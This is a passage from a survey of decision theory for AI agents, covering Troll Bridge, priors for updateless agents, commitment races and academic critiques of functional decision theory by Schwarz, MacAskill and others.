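The agent is now certain that crossing would make the bridge explode, no matter how confident it was in its own logic. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point. An agent that learns from experience may do no better. According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction could cross safely many times, earn 10 points each time, and then find the proof and never cross again.

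An EDT agent judges an action by assuming she takes it and working out what follows from that and what she already knows. In Troll Bridge, "I cross" and "crossing is provably bad" together imply "I am malfunctioning". Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, where the agent also avoids an action only because it would indicate an internal fault, and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he said that EDT fails on Troll Bridge and that variants of FDT will often succeed.

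They can succeed because an agent with a separate method for working out counterfactuals may still value crossing highly, even when she supposes she has proved that crossing is bad. If she does, step 2 fails. But this requires an account of where those counterfactuals come from. By 2021 Demski thought one solution might be that an agent's counterfactuals should match her conditional expectations in situations she really meets, but could differ inside a hypothetical argument like this one. He had not yet worked out a theory that does this.

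A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent who acts only on proofs would cross only if she had proved her logic consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because she would have to be insane to play it. The player can't know that the move is insane until she has worked out its consequences without assuming that it is. The commenter's defence works best for an agent who acts only on proofs, because she can't weigh a small risk. The EDT agent can weigh it, yet she refuses a bet that is excellent by her own estimate of that risk.

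Demski didn't expect trolls of this kind to be a common danger, and conceded that the problem might be too hard for any agent. It is still a useful test of theories, because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid the far more common spurious proofs, but agents that use it can still fall for the one in this problem. One attempt to generalise the rule, which ranks impossible suppositions by the length of the proofs against them, also fails on Eisenstat's problem.

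### Which prior an updateless agent should use

UDT raises the separate question of which beliefs the agent should act on. An ideal Bayesian's prior covers every possibility, but a real agent thinks of new ones over time, and her earliest beliefs are likely to be her worst.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent it landed tails, and asks for her money. She pays. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is still using the first toss. Her prior still gives heads and tails equal odds, so she pays again. At $100 a week, she would pay $5,200 in a year, even though she has known since the first request that the coin landed tails.

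Judged by her prior, she has made no mistake, because she would have collected $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. But a person in her place might start to wonder whether she was ever right to assume even odds. UDT, as Dai stated it, doesn't distinguish between learning how the coin landed, which she should ignore, and realising that her prior was unreasonable, which perhaps she shouldn't ignore.

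The difficulty grows when the uncertain fact is mathematical. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half and would like to commit to paying. Once she works out that the digit is even, the odd case is a contradiction. According to Dai, the early versions of UDT update on mathematical facts, so they drop the odd case from the calculation. He had tried to fix this with a second version, "UDT 2", but did not find the fix very satisfying.

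It is also unclear what the agent would do if the digit were odd. When Omega uses a coin, it can run her program with "heads" as the input and see what she does. If it instead tells her program that an even digit is odd, she may calculate the digit and discover the lie. To prevent this, Omega would have to change the part of her thinking that calculates the digit. Martín Soto could find no principled way to say which part that is, in a 2023 draft quoted in the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*.

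One participant in those comments suggested that she should treat the calculation as one more observation, which could be mistaken. Dai had worried that, although an agent can justify giving weight to unobserved worlds by supposing that all possible worlds exist, it seems to make no sense to suppose that impossible ones do. The suggestion may answer him, because a world in which she has miscalculated contains no contradiction and so isn't impossible. The participant accepted that the suggestion doesn't explain how to build an agent that reasons this way.

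Even if someone solved this, the agent would still need a prior over mathematics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call such an agent's prior "terrible" in *Understanding Trust* (2025). In MIRI's logical induction, the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. If it commits to the policy that looks best at that stage, all its later behavior will depend on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

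This helps explain Demski's 2021 remark that one could reasonably think updatelessness is doomed. One alternative, infra-Bayesianism, covers only part of UDT's scope because it requires pseudocausality, which means that a prediction counts only if the agent has some chance of reaching the predicted situation.

*Understanding Trust* also describes how an updateless agent could make up for a bad prior. Suppose Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias, asks the agent for $10 on heads and may pay her $100 on tails, but first lets her watch some practice tosses. If Omega bases its payment on what she would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to use them, and to pay if she puts the chance of heads below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them. So an agent following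 UDT learns from evidence unless there is a reason not to. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for mathematical evidence, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

### Racing to commit

An agent that can wait before it becomes updateless has time to improve its prior, but other agents may give it a reason not to wait. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. So each wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they die.

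Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats regardless of who started it. Whoever commits first can control the others. Who counts as first depends on how much each agent has learned about the others' commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time, so an agent that thinks for longer may discover a commitment it then has to accommodate. Becoming updateless means making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it early, while they still know little.

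In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

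The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be close and still lead to conflict. Suppose A and B divide a resource, A's utility is its share x, and B's utility is the square root of its own share, 1 − x. The Nash solution gives A about 66.7% and B 33.3%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 61.8% and B 38.2%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands add up to 104.9% of the resource. If neither side can back down, they fight over less than 5% of the resource, even though both demands are reasonable.

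Kokotajlo considers the objection that humans rarely end up in such fights. He replies that an AI system can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and that its threats may be more credible and harder to punish. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, but in a September 2020 note he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

Dai's puzzle about mixed populations, which involves no threats, pairs agents at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. Most use UDT and a few use CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. The table uses Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection) and assumes that the UDT agents cooperate.

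| | Partner uses UDT | Partner uses CDT | Average if 10% use CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| CDT agent | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

If a fraction c of a large population uses CDT and the rest use UDT, a UDT agent averages 2 − 2c and a CDT agent averages 3 − 2c, which is 1 more. The UDT agents all reason alike, so if one defected they all would, and everyone would get 1. Since 2 − 2c is larger than 1 whenever c is below one half, their best policy in that case is to keep cooperating, even though the CDT agents exploit them.

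This is awkward for people who recommend UDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer. UDT agents get the most they can as a group, but any one of them would have done better as a CDT agent if the others had stayed the same. If agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, CDT will spread until cooperation is no longer beneficial. The problem disappears if UDT agents can recognise one another and cooperate only among themselves, so a lot depends on how easily agents can read each other's code. Dai posed the puzzle without saying what he thought followed from it.

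### Repairs since 2018

The $5 and $10 problem looks easy from the outside because whoever poses it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most of the difficulty lies in making this division. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames address the division directly. His factored sets, from 2021, describe possible worlds as combinations of independent factors and derive an order in time from the factors that each variable depends on. Both give theorists new ways to describe an agent's place in the world without assuming a causal graph, but neither includes a rule for choosing an action. Garrabrant hoped that their successors would dissolve the question of CDT versus EDT.

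In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a rule for agents who become aware of new possibilities. Such an agent works out what prior she should have had if she had known of the possibility from the start. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

They test this on a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against someone who predicts her perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If she is committed to daring, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, but a "crazy" predictor dares regardless. If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, committing to dare has an expected value of −10p, and swerving in response to a dare gets her −1, so she should be ready to swerve when p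 is above 1/10.

Suppose crazy predictors never occurred to Alice until she saw one dare. She crashes if she sticks to her plan, but if she revises her prior to give crazy predictors a probability above 1/10, she swerves and loses only 1. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare in order to put the idea in her head, and then she swerves for him too. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the theory can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal version and accept that others may sometimes exploit it.

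They leave open how the agent should set its prior and how it should handle mathematical uncertainty. Their proposal also may not help with Omega's weekly visits. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a member of the team explained that they had meant an agent to revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors. Seeing the same coin lead to the same request for another week reveals no new possibility, so the agent would revise its prior only if this prompted such reflection.

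Two other lines of work concern how an updateless agent can make its choices separately. Dai's first version of UDT, which chose one action at a time, can get stuck on a poor policy. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and won't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two thirds, it does better by choosing red, and it may get stuck with $5. Choosing a whole policy at once avoids this, but no real agent can calculate in advance what to do in every possible situation. In 2024 posts on "UDT 1.01", Alex Appel looked for a middle way, in which the agent works out each action when it is needed but accounts for the effects that action has through predictions made elsewhere. Such an agent still needs a prior.

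Demski and colleagues asked when a UDT agent would want to rewrite itself. The version that chooses a whole policy never would, if an agent's rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-rewriting then has an equally valuable equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. But the proof is almost trivial, because the agent settles its whole policy in one calculation and never has to trust a later self.

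They proved a more interesting result for the version that chooses one action at a time, where the agent knows that her later actions will follow UDT but not what they will be. They had to assume that each act of self-modification changes a single response, and that the agent can judge the value of a future choice without knowing what it will be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. They call the results they hope for next, which would cover mathematical uncertainty, "still woefully unrealistic".

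Proposals about commitment races have had less success. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an AI could resist pressure from another by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster. That would still be valuable in a case like the 104.9% above. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, treats the problem as unsolved in *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). It points out that being able to make credible commitments can also help, since two AI systems could each agree to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment.

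*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) suggests that the theory's unusual advice is better understood as "cooperating with your past self" than as a theory of rational choice. This reading makes the advice easier to accept for an agent who would have wanted to commit earlier, but it is harder to apply to an AI that is blackmailed the moment it is created, since that AI has no past self. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, from the same month, argues that an agent in that position has a reason to refuse only if some claim about reality is true, for instance that other branches exist in which its refusal prevents the blackmail, or that it is an abstract computation and not a body. The Bomb case, philosophers' best-known objection to FDT, involves the same difference between a good policy and a good act. If the second post is right, mathematics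 alone will not settle the dispute.

### Whether a longer list is progress

Most of the problems on Dai's list were known before 2023. Demski and Garrabrant trace the $5 and $10 problem to 2013, and Kokotajlo found that people had discussed commitment races as early as 2009. Logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness were on the 2018 list of problems in embedded agency. So theorists already knew about the main difficulties in 2018 but failed to solve them.

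Researchers did learn from this work. Troll Bridge rules out a whole family of fixes for the $5 and $10 problem, including some that nobody has proposed yet. Macé and colleagues found that two attractive properties conflict, so nobody needs to keep looking for a theory that always has both. These results are progress by the ordinary standards of mathematics, where an impossibility proof counts as much as a construction. Theorists can also now check any new account of counterfactuals against Troll Bridge.

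The question of which prior to use has not improved in this way. Theorists have better examples of bad priors than they had in 2009, but no agreed test for a good one. The same is true of Dai's question about selfish values. It is hard to say what a partial solution to either problem would look like, and a longer list of difficulties mostly records further confusion.

For AI safety, the speed of progress matters as well as its quality. Dai published UDT in August 2009 and had fixed its first serious fault by February 2010. A main attraction of the theory was that agents that followed it would have no reason to rewrite themselves, yet Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem to that effect before their own in 2025. Few people were working on the theory, and MIRI's secrecy may have slowed those who were, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the delay. But Dai published his list nine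 months before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, so the theory had stalled while it still had institutional support.

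## What academic philosophy accepted and rejected

MIRI's researchers presented functional decision theory (FDT) to academic philosophers in two papers. *The Journal of Philosophy* published one in 2020. A philosophy journal rejected the other, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, and one of the referees posted his report online. Philosophers have since borrowed from the theory and disputed it, but almost none have adopted it.

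### Death in Damascus and Mount Olympus

Soares wrote the published paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois. MIRI announced a first version in March 2017 and claimed that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every problem the paper considers (*New paper*, 2017). Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it at a workshop on formal epistemology in Seattle that May. The journal accepted it two and a half years later, as MIRI reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). In the 2017 abstract, both standard theories "face fatal counterexamples", but the word "fatal" does not appear in the published abstract.

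Because philosophers disagree so much about Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares tried to base their case on problems in which most readers would agree on the right choice.

Their argument against evidential decision theory (EDT) uses a case called XOR Blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether a homeowner has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is good evidence that she has no termites. But her willingness to pay affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites. Suppose one house in 100 has termites. People who would pay lose $10,990 on average, $10,000 of it to termites and $990 to the predictor. People who would refuse lose only the $10,000.

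Agents who follow FDT or causal decision theory (CDT) refuse, as would an EDT agent who chose her policy before any letter came. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* therefore treats the case as an objection more to updating on the letter than to EDT's way of comparing options.

The case against CDT starts from an older puzzle. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday where she would be, his predictions are perfect, and he must go where he predicted. She values her life at $1,000 and can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If p is her probability of staying, a CDT agent values staying at 1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000 × p − 1, so each option looks better the more she expects to choose the other. In the philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT, she keeps deliberating until the two values are equal, at p = 0.5005. She may then do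 either, so this version permits her to pay $1 to flee even though she will die in Aleppo if she does.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, added a coin to the story. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the traveller can buy a coin that Death can't predict and let it choose the city. The coin raises her chance of survival from zero to one half, which is worth $499 after the $1 price. But a CDT agent doesn't buy the coin, because wherever she thinks Death is, she values at least one of the two cities at $500 or more.

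Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They designed another case, Death on Olympus, to be a problem for every standard version. In this case, the traveller can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The table gives her payoffs in dollars.

| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
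|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She goes to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death goes, an agent does better in either city than on the mountain. A CDT agent therefore chooses a city, where Death finds her, and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which Death goes where she goes, because Death's destination depends on the same decision procedure as hers, so she climbs the mountain and gets $500. An EDT agent climbs too, but Levinstein and Soares think she does so for the wrong reason, since she would also pay the predictor in XOR Blackmail.

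They admit that nobody has a full theory of the impossible suppositions FDT requires, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one. They say that FDT cannot succeed without both theories, unless someone finds another way to state it. So the journal accepted an argument against the standard theories together with a sketch of a replacement.

Their last example shows how much depends on the missing parts. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, a gunman has to decide whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which makes life in the country worse by 30 units. Of the others, 10% shoot and always hit, which makes life better by 10. Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent can't answer until somebody specifies how the lesion and the decision procedure jointly produce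 the act. In the version they work out, the procedure sometimes has no control over the act. When it does have control, shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

so it recommends shooting. But with the story's original figures, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7, while those who abstain get 0. Levinstein and Soares answer that shooters do worse only because of factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists explain their own poor results in Newcomb's problem in much the same way. Comparing how rich each theory's followers become can't settle the dispute unless both sides first agree on which factors to ignore.

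### Schwarz's complaints about the 2017 paper

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He recommended that they make major revisions and resubmit, but they had already revised it once, and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018), he separated his reasons for not recommending publication from his reasons for thinking the theory false. He thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after more rewriting. He did not think the editors rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. The best philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

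Schwarz's first complaint was that the paper gives different accounts of what an FDT agent should suppose. In some places the agent asks what would happen if she took one box, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If she can see that box B is empty, taking only B would get her nothing, but if FDT recommended taking only B, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised dropping the first question because the paper gave no argument for its surprising answer to it. The first question also makes no sense in blackmail cases, where the advantage of refusing is that the threat probably never comes, which leaves the agent nothing to refuse.

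He was also worried about the second question, because it asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. When mathematicians assume a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An agent who supposes this while remaining certain of arithmetic may no longer have coherent probabilities. The paper also doesn't explain what else to hold fixed, such as whether FDT's answers to all other problems stay the same when the agent supposes that it gives a different answer in one. If they don't, she might choose an act because of its advantages in a different problem.

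Schwarz also criticised the scholarship. Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, though both closely resemble FDT. They claimed that an important theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences, applies to FDT. Schwarz thought that FDT violates the theorem's first two assumptions. He also found their criticism of rival theories mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. They wrote as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT sometimes fail, but he knew of no case in which CDT, properly stated, gives an answer he would reject.

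Better writing could have removed many of these faults. Dai suggested that MIRI should have presented the theory to philosophers as a puzzle, not as an advance. That would also have helped, since several of the complaints are about claims of superiority. But no revision could have solved the problem of impossible suppositions, which Yudkowsky and Soares had already named as an open problem.

### Why Schwarz thinks the theory is false

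Schwarz's other objections concern the paper's substance rather than its writing. He imagines a woman who has done something that would ruin her if it became known. She can keep it secret by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Schwarz thinks she would be "insane" not to pay. People who refuse seldom receive such threats, but he considers this irrelevant because she has already received one.

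FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer very rarely threatens people who would refuse. If ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when people who refuse receive the threat less than a millionth as often as people who pay. Schwarz's example therefore combines a tiny demand with a huge loss and an extremely rare mistake by the blackmailer. He accepted that this was a weak objection on its own, since neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

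He then questioned whether FDT agents do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. Even by that standard, they would do badly in a world where someone set out to punish them.

In Schwarz's stranger case, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place is childless and content. A commenter on the post objected that the story can't be true of every generation, because the first ancestor to follow FDT would have had no reason to believe that his father had followed it. Schwarz answered that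 he had not assumed a perfect link between father and son, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. They do better if one also counts the sons who would never have been born, but those sons don't exist.

Schwarz had another explanation for why refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin seem sensible. A CDT agent can do both if what she cares about is changed. If she cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own, she will cooperate, and if she is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission, she won't pay. Evolution may have given people such feelings. An engineer who wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours could build them in, and Schwarz would rather build that agent than one that follows FDT. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

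### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill gave this kind of objection its best-known form in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). In his example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and was to put a bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining that it had predicted Right.

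Let D be the number of dollars the agent would pay to avoid this death. The table shows what each choice costs her, first on average before the prediction and then after she has seen the bomb.

| | Average cost before the prediction | Cost once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left even if it holds a bomb | D × 10⁻²⁴ | D |
| Take Right if Left holds a bomb | about $100 | $100 |

Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless D is above about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If D is $10 million, the Left policy costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average, so an FDT agent takes Left even though she can see the bomb. This choice depends on how reliable the predictor is. If the predictor were wrong once in 1,000 cases, the Left policy would cost $10,000 on average with the same D, and an FDT agent would take Right.

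CDT and EDT agents take Right in any case. MacAskill thinks they are obviously correct because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. He considers it one of the most basic requirements of any decision theory.

Demski replied under MacAskill's post that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. An agent who takes Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than an agent who takes Right. He compared objecting that she burns in the remaining case to objecting to an excellent bet because it happened to lose. He also wanted anyone who describes a decision problem to say how agents get into it. If the description of Bomb leaves out the predictor's error rate, the agent is choosing between death and losing $100, and an FDT agent pays the $100.Specifying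 the error rate makes all the cases in which she finds no bomb part of the problem.

MacAskill answered this in his post with an example. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has now tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. If she should judge by her earlier probabilities, it seems that she should eat avocado. Demski pointed out that, even by those probabilities, eating whichever she turns out to like is a better policy than always eating avocado. In ordinary cases, then, the policy that is best in advance also leads to the best act at the time. The two differ when something else, such as a prediction, depends on what the agent would do in a situation she may never reach.

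*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, just as a calculator and a person who correctly predicts its answer both depend on addition. This explains why it is good to be someone who takes Left, but it is less convincing as a reply to MacAskill, because the agent in his example already knows the prediction.

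A commenter found a version of the objection that works, at least for humans. It depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, what the real agent does on seeing one had no influence on the prediction, and UDT recommends that the real agent take Right. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she would reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and would take Right. UDT can't recommend Right for this reason, because it assumes that agents have no such selfish values. The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but not for AI design, since there seems to be no reason to build an AI that is selfish in this way.

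Both sides accept the arithmetic. MacAskill also accepts that one can have good reason to become the kind of agent who makes locally bad choices, but he denies that this makes the choices right. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure an agent should run, while CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, so FDT is not really their rival. Demski thinks the two questions can't be separated, because the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best act. He adds that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often prefer FDT to their own, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. However, a CDT agent would prefer FDT only for problems where changing her procedure can still influence the prediction, as son-of-CDT shows.

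### When a predictor runs the same algorithm

The Bomb objection depends on knowing what FDT recommends, which MacAskill's other objections put in doubt. A predictor can often do better than chance without anything like a copy of the agent's algorithm. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could just ask people where they come from. An EDT agent would still take one box. But nationality is not a computation that the agent is running, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems that could actually arise.

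Levinstein and Soares accept that a blue-eyed FDT agent should take two boxes if 99% of blue-eyed people do and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Demski also doubted that taking one box is always right when the prediction is so crude, and he thought there might be intermediate cases. For example, if some Scots choose as they do because of a story they heard as children, an agent who heard it too may have a little control over what people like her do, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. MacAskill responds that making the choice depend on how the predictor works gives up much of FDT's appeal, because the usual reasons for taking one box have nothing to do with that.

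He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive" and different functions if it means what ours does, and nothing inside them determines which meaning is right. Whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what the agent should choose, would then depend on how someone chose to read the symbols.

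Demski agreed that defining logical counterfactuals was a big challenge. He said the difficulty would be damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. A CDT agent also needs to be told what causes what, and anyone who thinks that suffering consists in certain computations already needs facts about which computations a brain performs. These replies show that other views face similar difficulties, but they don't settle what an FDT agent should do when she meets the Scottish predictor. Until that is settled, philosophers who like FDT's advice in the famous cases can't apply the theory with confidence to new ones.

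### Older theories with similar advice

Philosophers had defended choices that leave the agent worse off at the time for decades before FDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing.

Gauthier would count an act as rational if it expresses the disposition that serves a person best, so the hitchhiker should pay, because being trustworthy got her out of the desert. On Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, she should carry out a plan that was good when she made it, even if the remaining part is now a loss. On Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, she should do what she would have bound herself to do if she could. Derek Parfit thought that it can be rational to make oneself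 irrational, so becoming someone who pays can be rational even though paying is not. Under MacAskill's proposal, which he calls global CDT, one also judges acts, characters, rules and anything else separately, each by its causal consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be.

The theories differ when the traveller has made no plan. Suppose she is unconscious when the driver finds her and learns about the arrangement only in the city. Resolute choice gives her no reason to pay, because she never resolved to do anything. Meacham's theory does, because she would have bound herself if she had been awake, and so does FDT. Of the older theories, Meacham's is the closest to FDT. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* credits one of his footnotes with an early discussion of how far back an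 agent should go when she asks what she would have bound herself to do. This is the question of which prior to use, which UDT's developers still haven't resolved.

FDT mainly adds an account of copies to Meacham's theory. In a twin prisoner's dilemma where the twins are too far apart to exchange signals, one twin can't follow the advice to act as she would have bound herself to act unless she knows whether binding herself would affect the other. According to FDT, it would. This idea also has forerunners. John Leslie argued in the journal *Mind* in 1991 that someone with a perfect clone who kills a bird with a stone thereby ensures that the clone kills one too. He called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Spohn has defended an unusual version of CDT under which taking one box is rational.

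FDT's new contribution is a single formula that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating with the twin and refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail. FDT also explains why an agent should act on its link to the prediction and to the twin, but not on its link to the termites. But the formula's advantage over the older theories comes from the idea of a shared computation, which nobody has worked out.

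### How later philosophers have used the theory

The usual survey figures are weak evidence of FDT's influence. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. The survey came eight years before the FDT paper, and a philosopher who takes one box may accept EDT instead. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) joked that the theory has no academic supporters.

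Some philosophers who reject FDT still find it worth developing. Alexander Kocurek of the University of California, San Diego, for example, accepts CDT but argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can work like "the winner of the election", which could have referred to someone else. An agent who doesn't know which algorithm she has can suppose that it is one that takes a single box. That is an ordinary possibility, and supposing it is enough to give FDT's usual advice. Schwarz had suggested something similar in his report.

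The difficulty returns for an agent who is certain which function she computes. Few humans are ever in that position, but an AI that can read its own source code might be, and MIRI developed the theory with such agents in mind. For them, Kocurek offers a partial answer to Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities. He distinguishes the agent's use of the word "not" from the theorist's. Inside an impossible supposition, the agent may be certain of both A and what she calls "not A", but her probabilities are still coherent as long as the theorist's "not" keeps its normal meaning. This narrows the problem to the case that matters most for AI, though Kocurek doesn't claim to have a complete theory of how an agent should assign those probabilities.

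In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute criticised the whole field for comparing theories without saying how to measure success. His examples include Levinstein and Soares, who assert that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right but give no formal standard. Sjölander judges a theory by how well people would do on average if a policy-maker taught it to everyone. His own proposal, personal decision theory, tells each agent to maximise her own expected outcome instead of the average for people in general. By his measure it is the best theory if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects them only through their acts. If smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, Sjölander's CDT agents all smoke, while followers of personal decision theory smoke only if it is good for them.

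Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two boxes if people follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT does better than EDT only if

Δ < x / z

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, teaching people EDT is better as soon as it changes the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor can't detect the change at all, CDT is better. On his assumptions, any other theory that always takes one box does exactly as well as EDT, and that would include FDT when the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. This is close to the standard that FDT's defenders use, and it states exactly what they need to assume about the predictor. But it is a standard for choosing what to teach, so MacAskill could accept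 the whole result and still take both boxes.

In August 2026 Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defended CDT by asking how a predictor could work. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes predictors who use statistical patterns in people's history and physical measurements. They need only today's technology and are accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in these cases.

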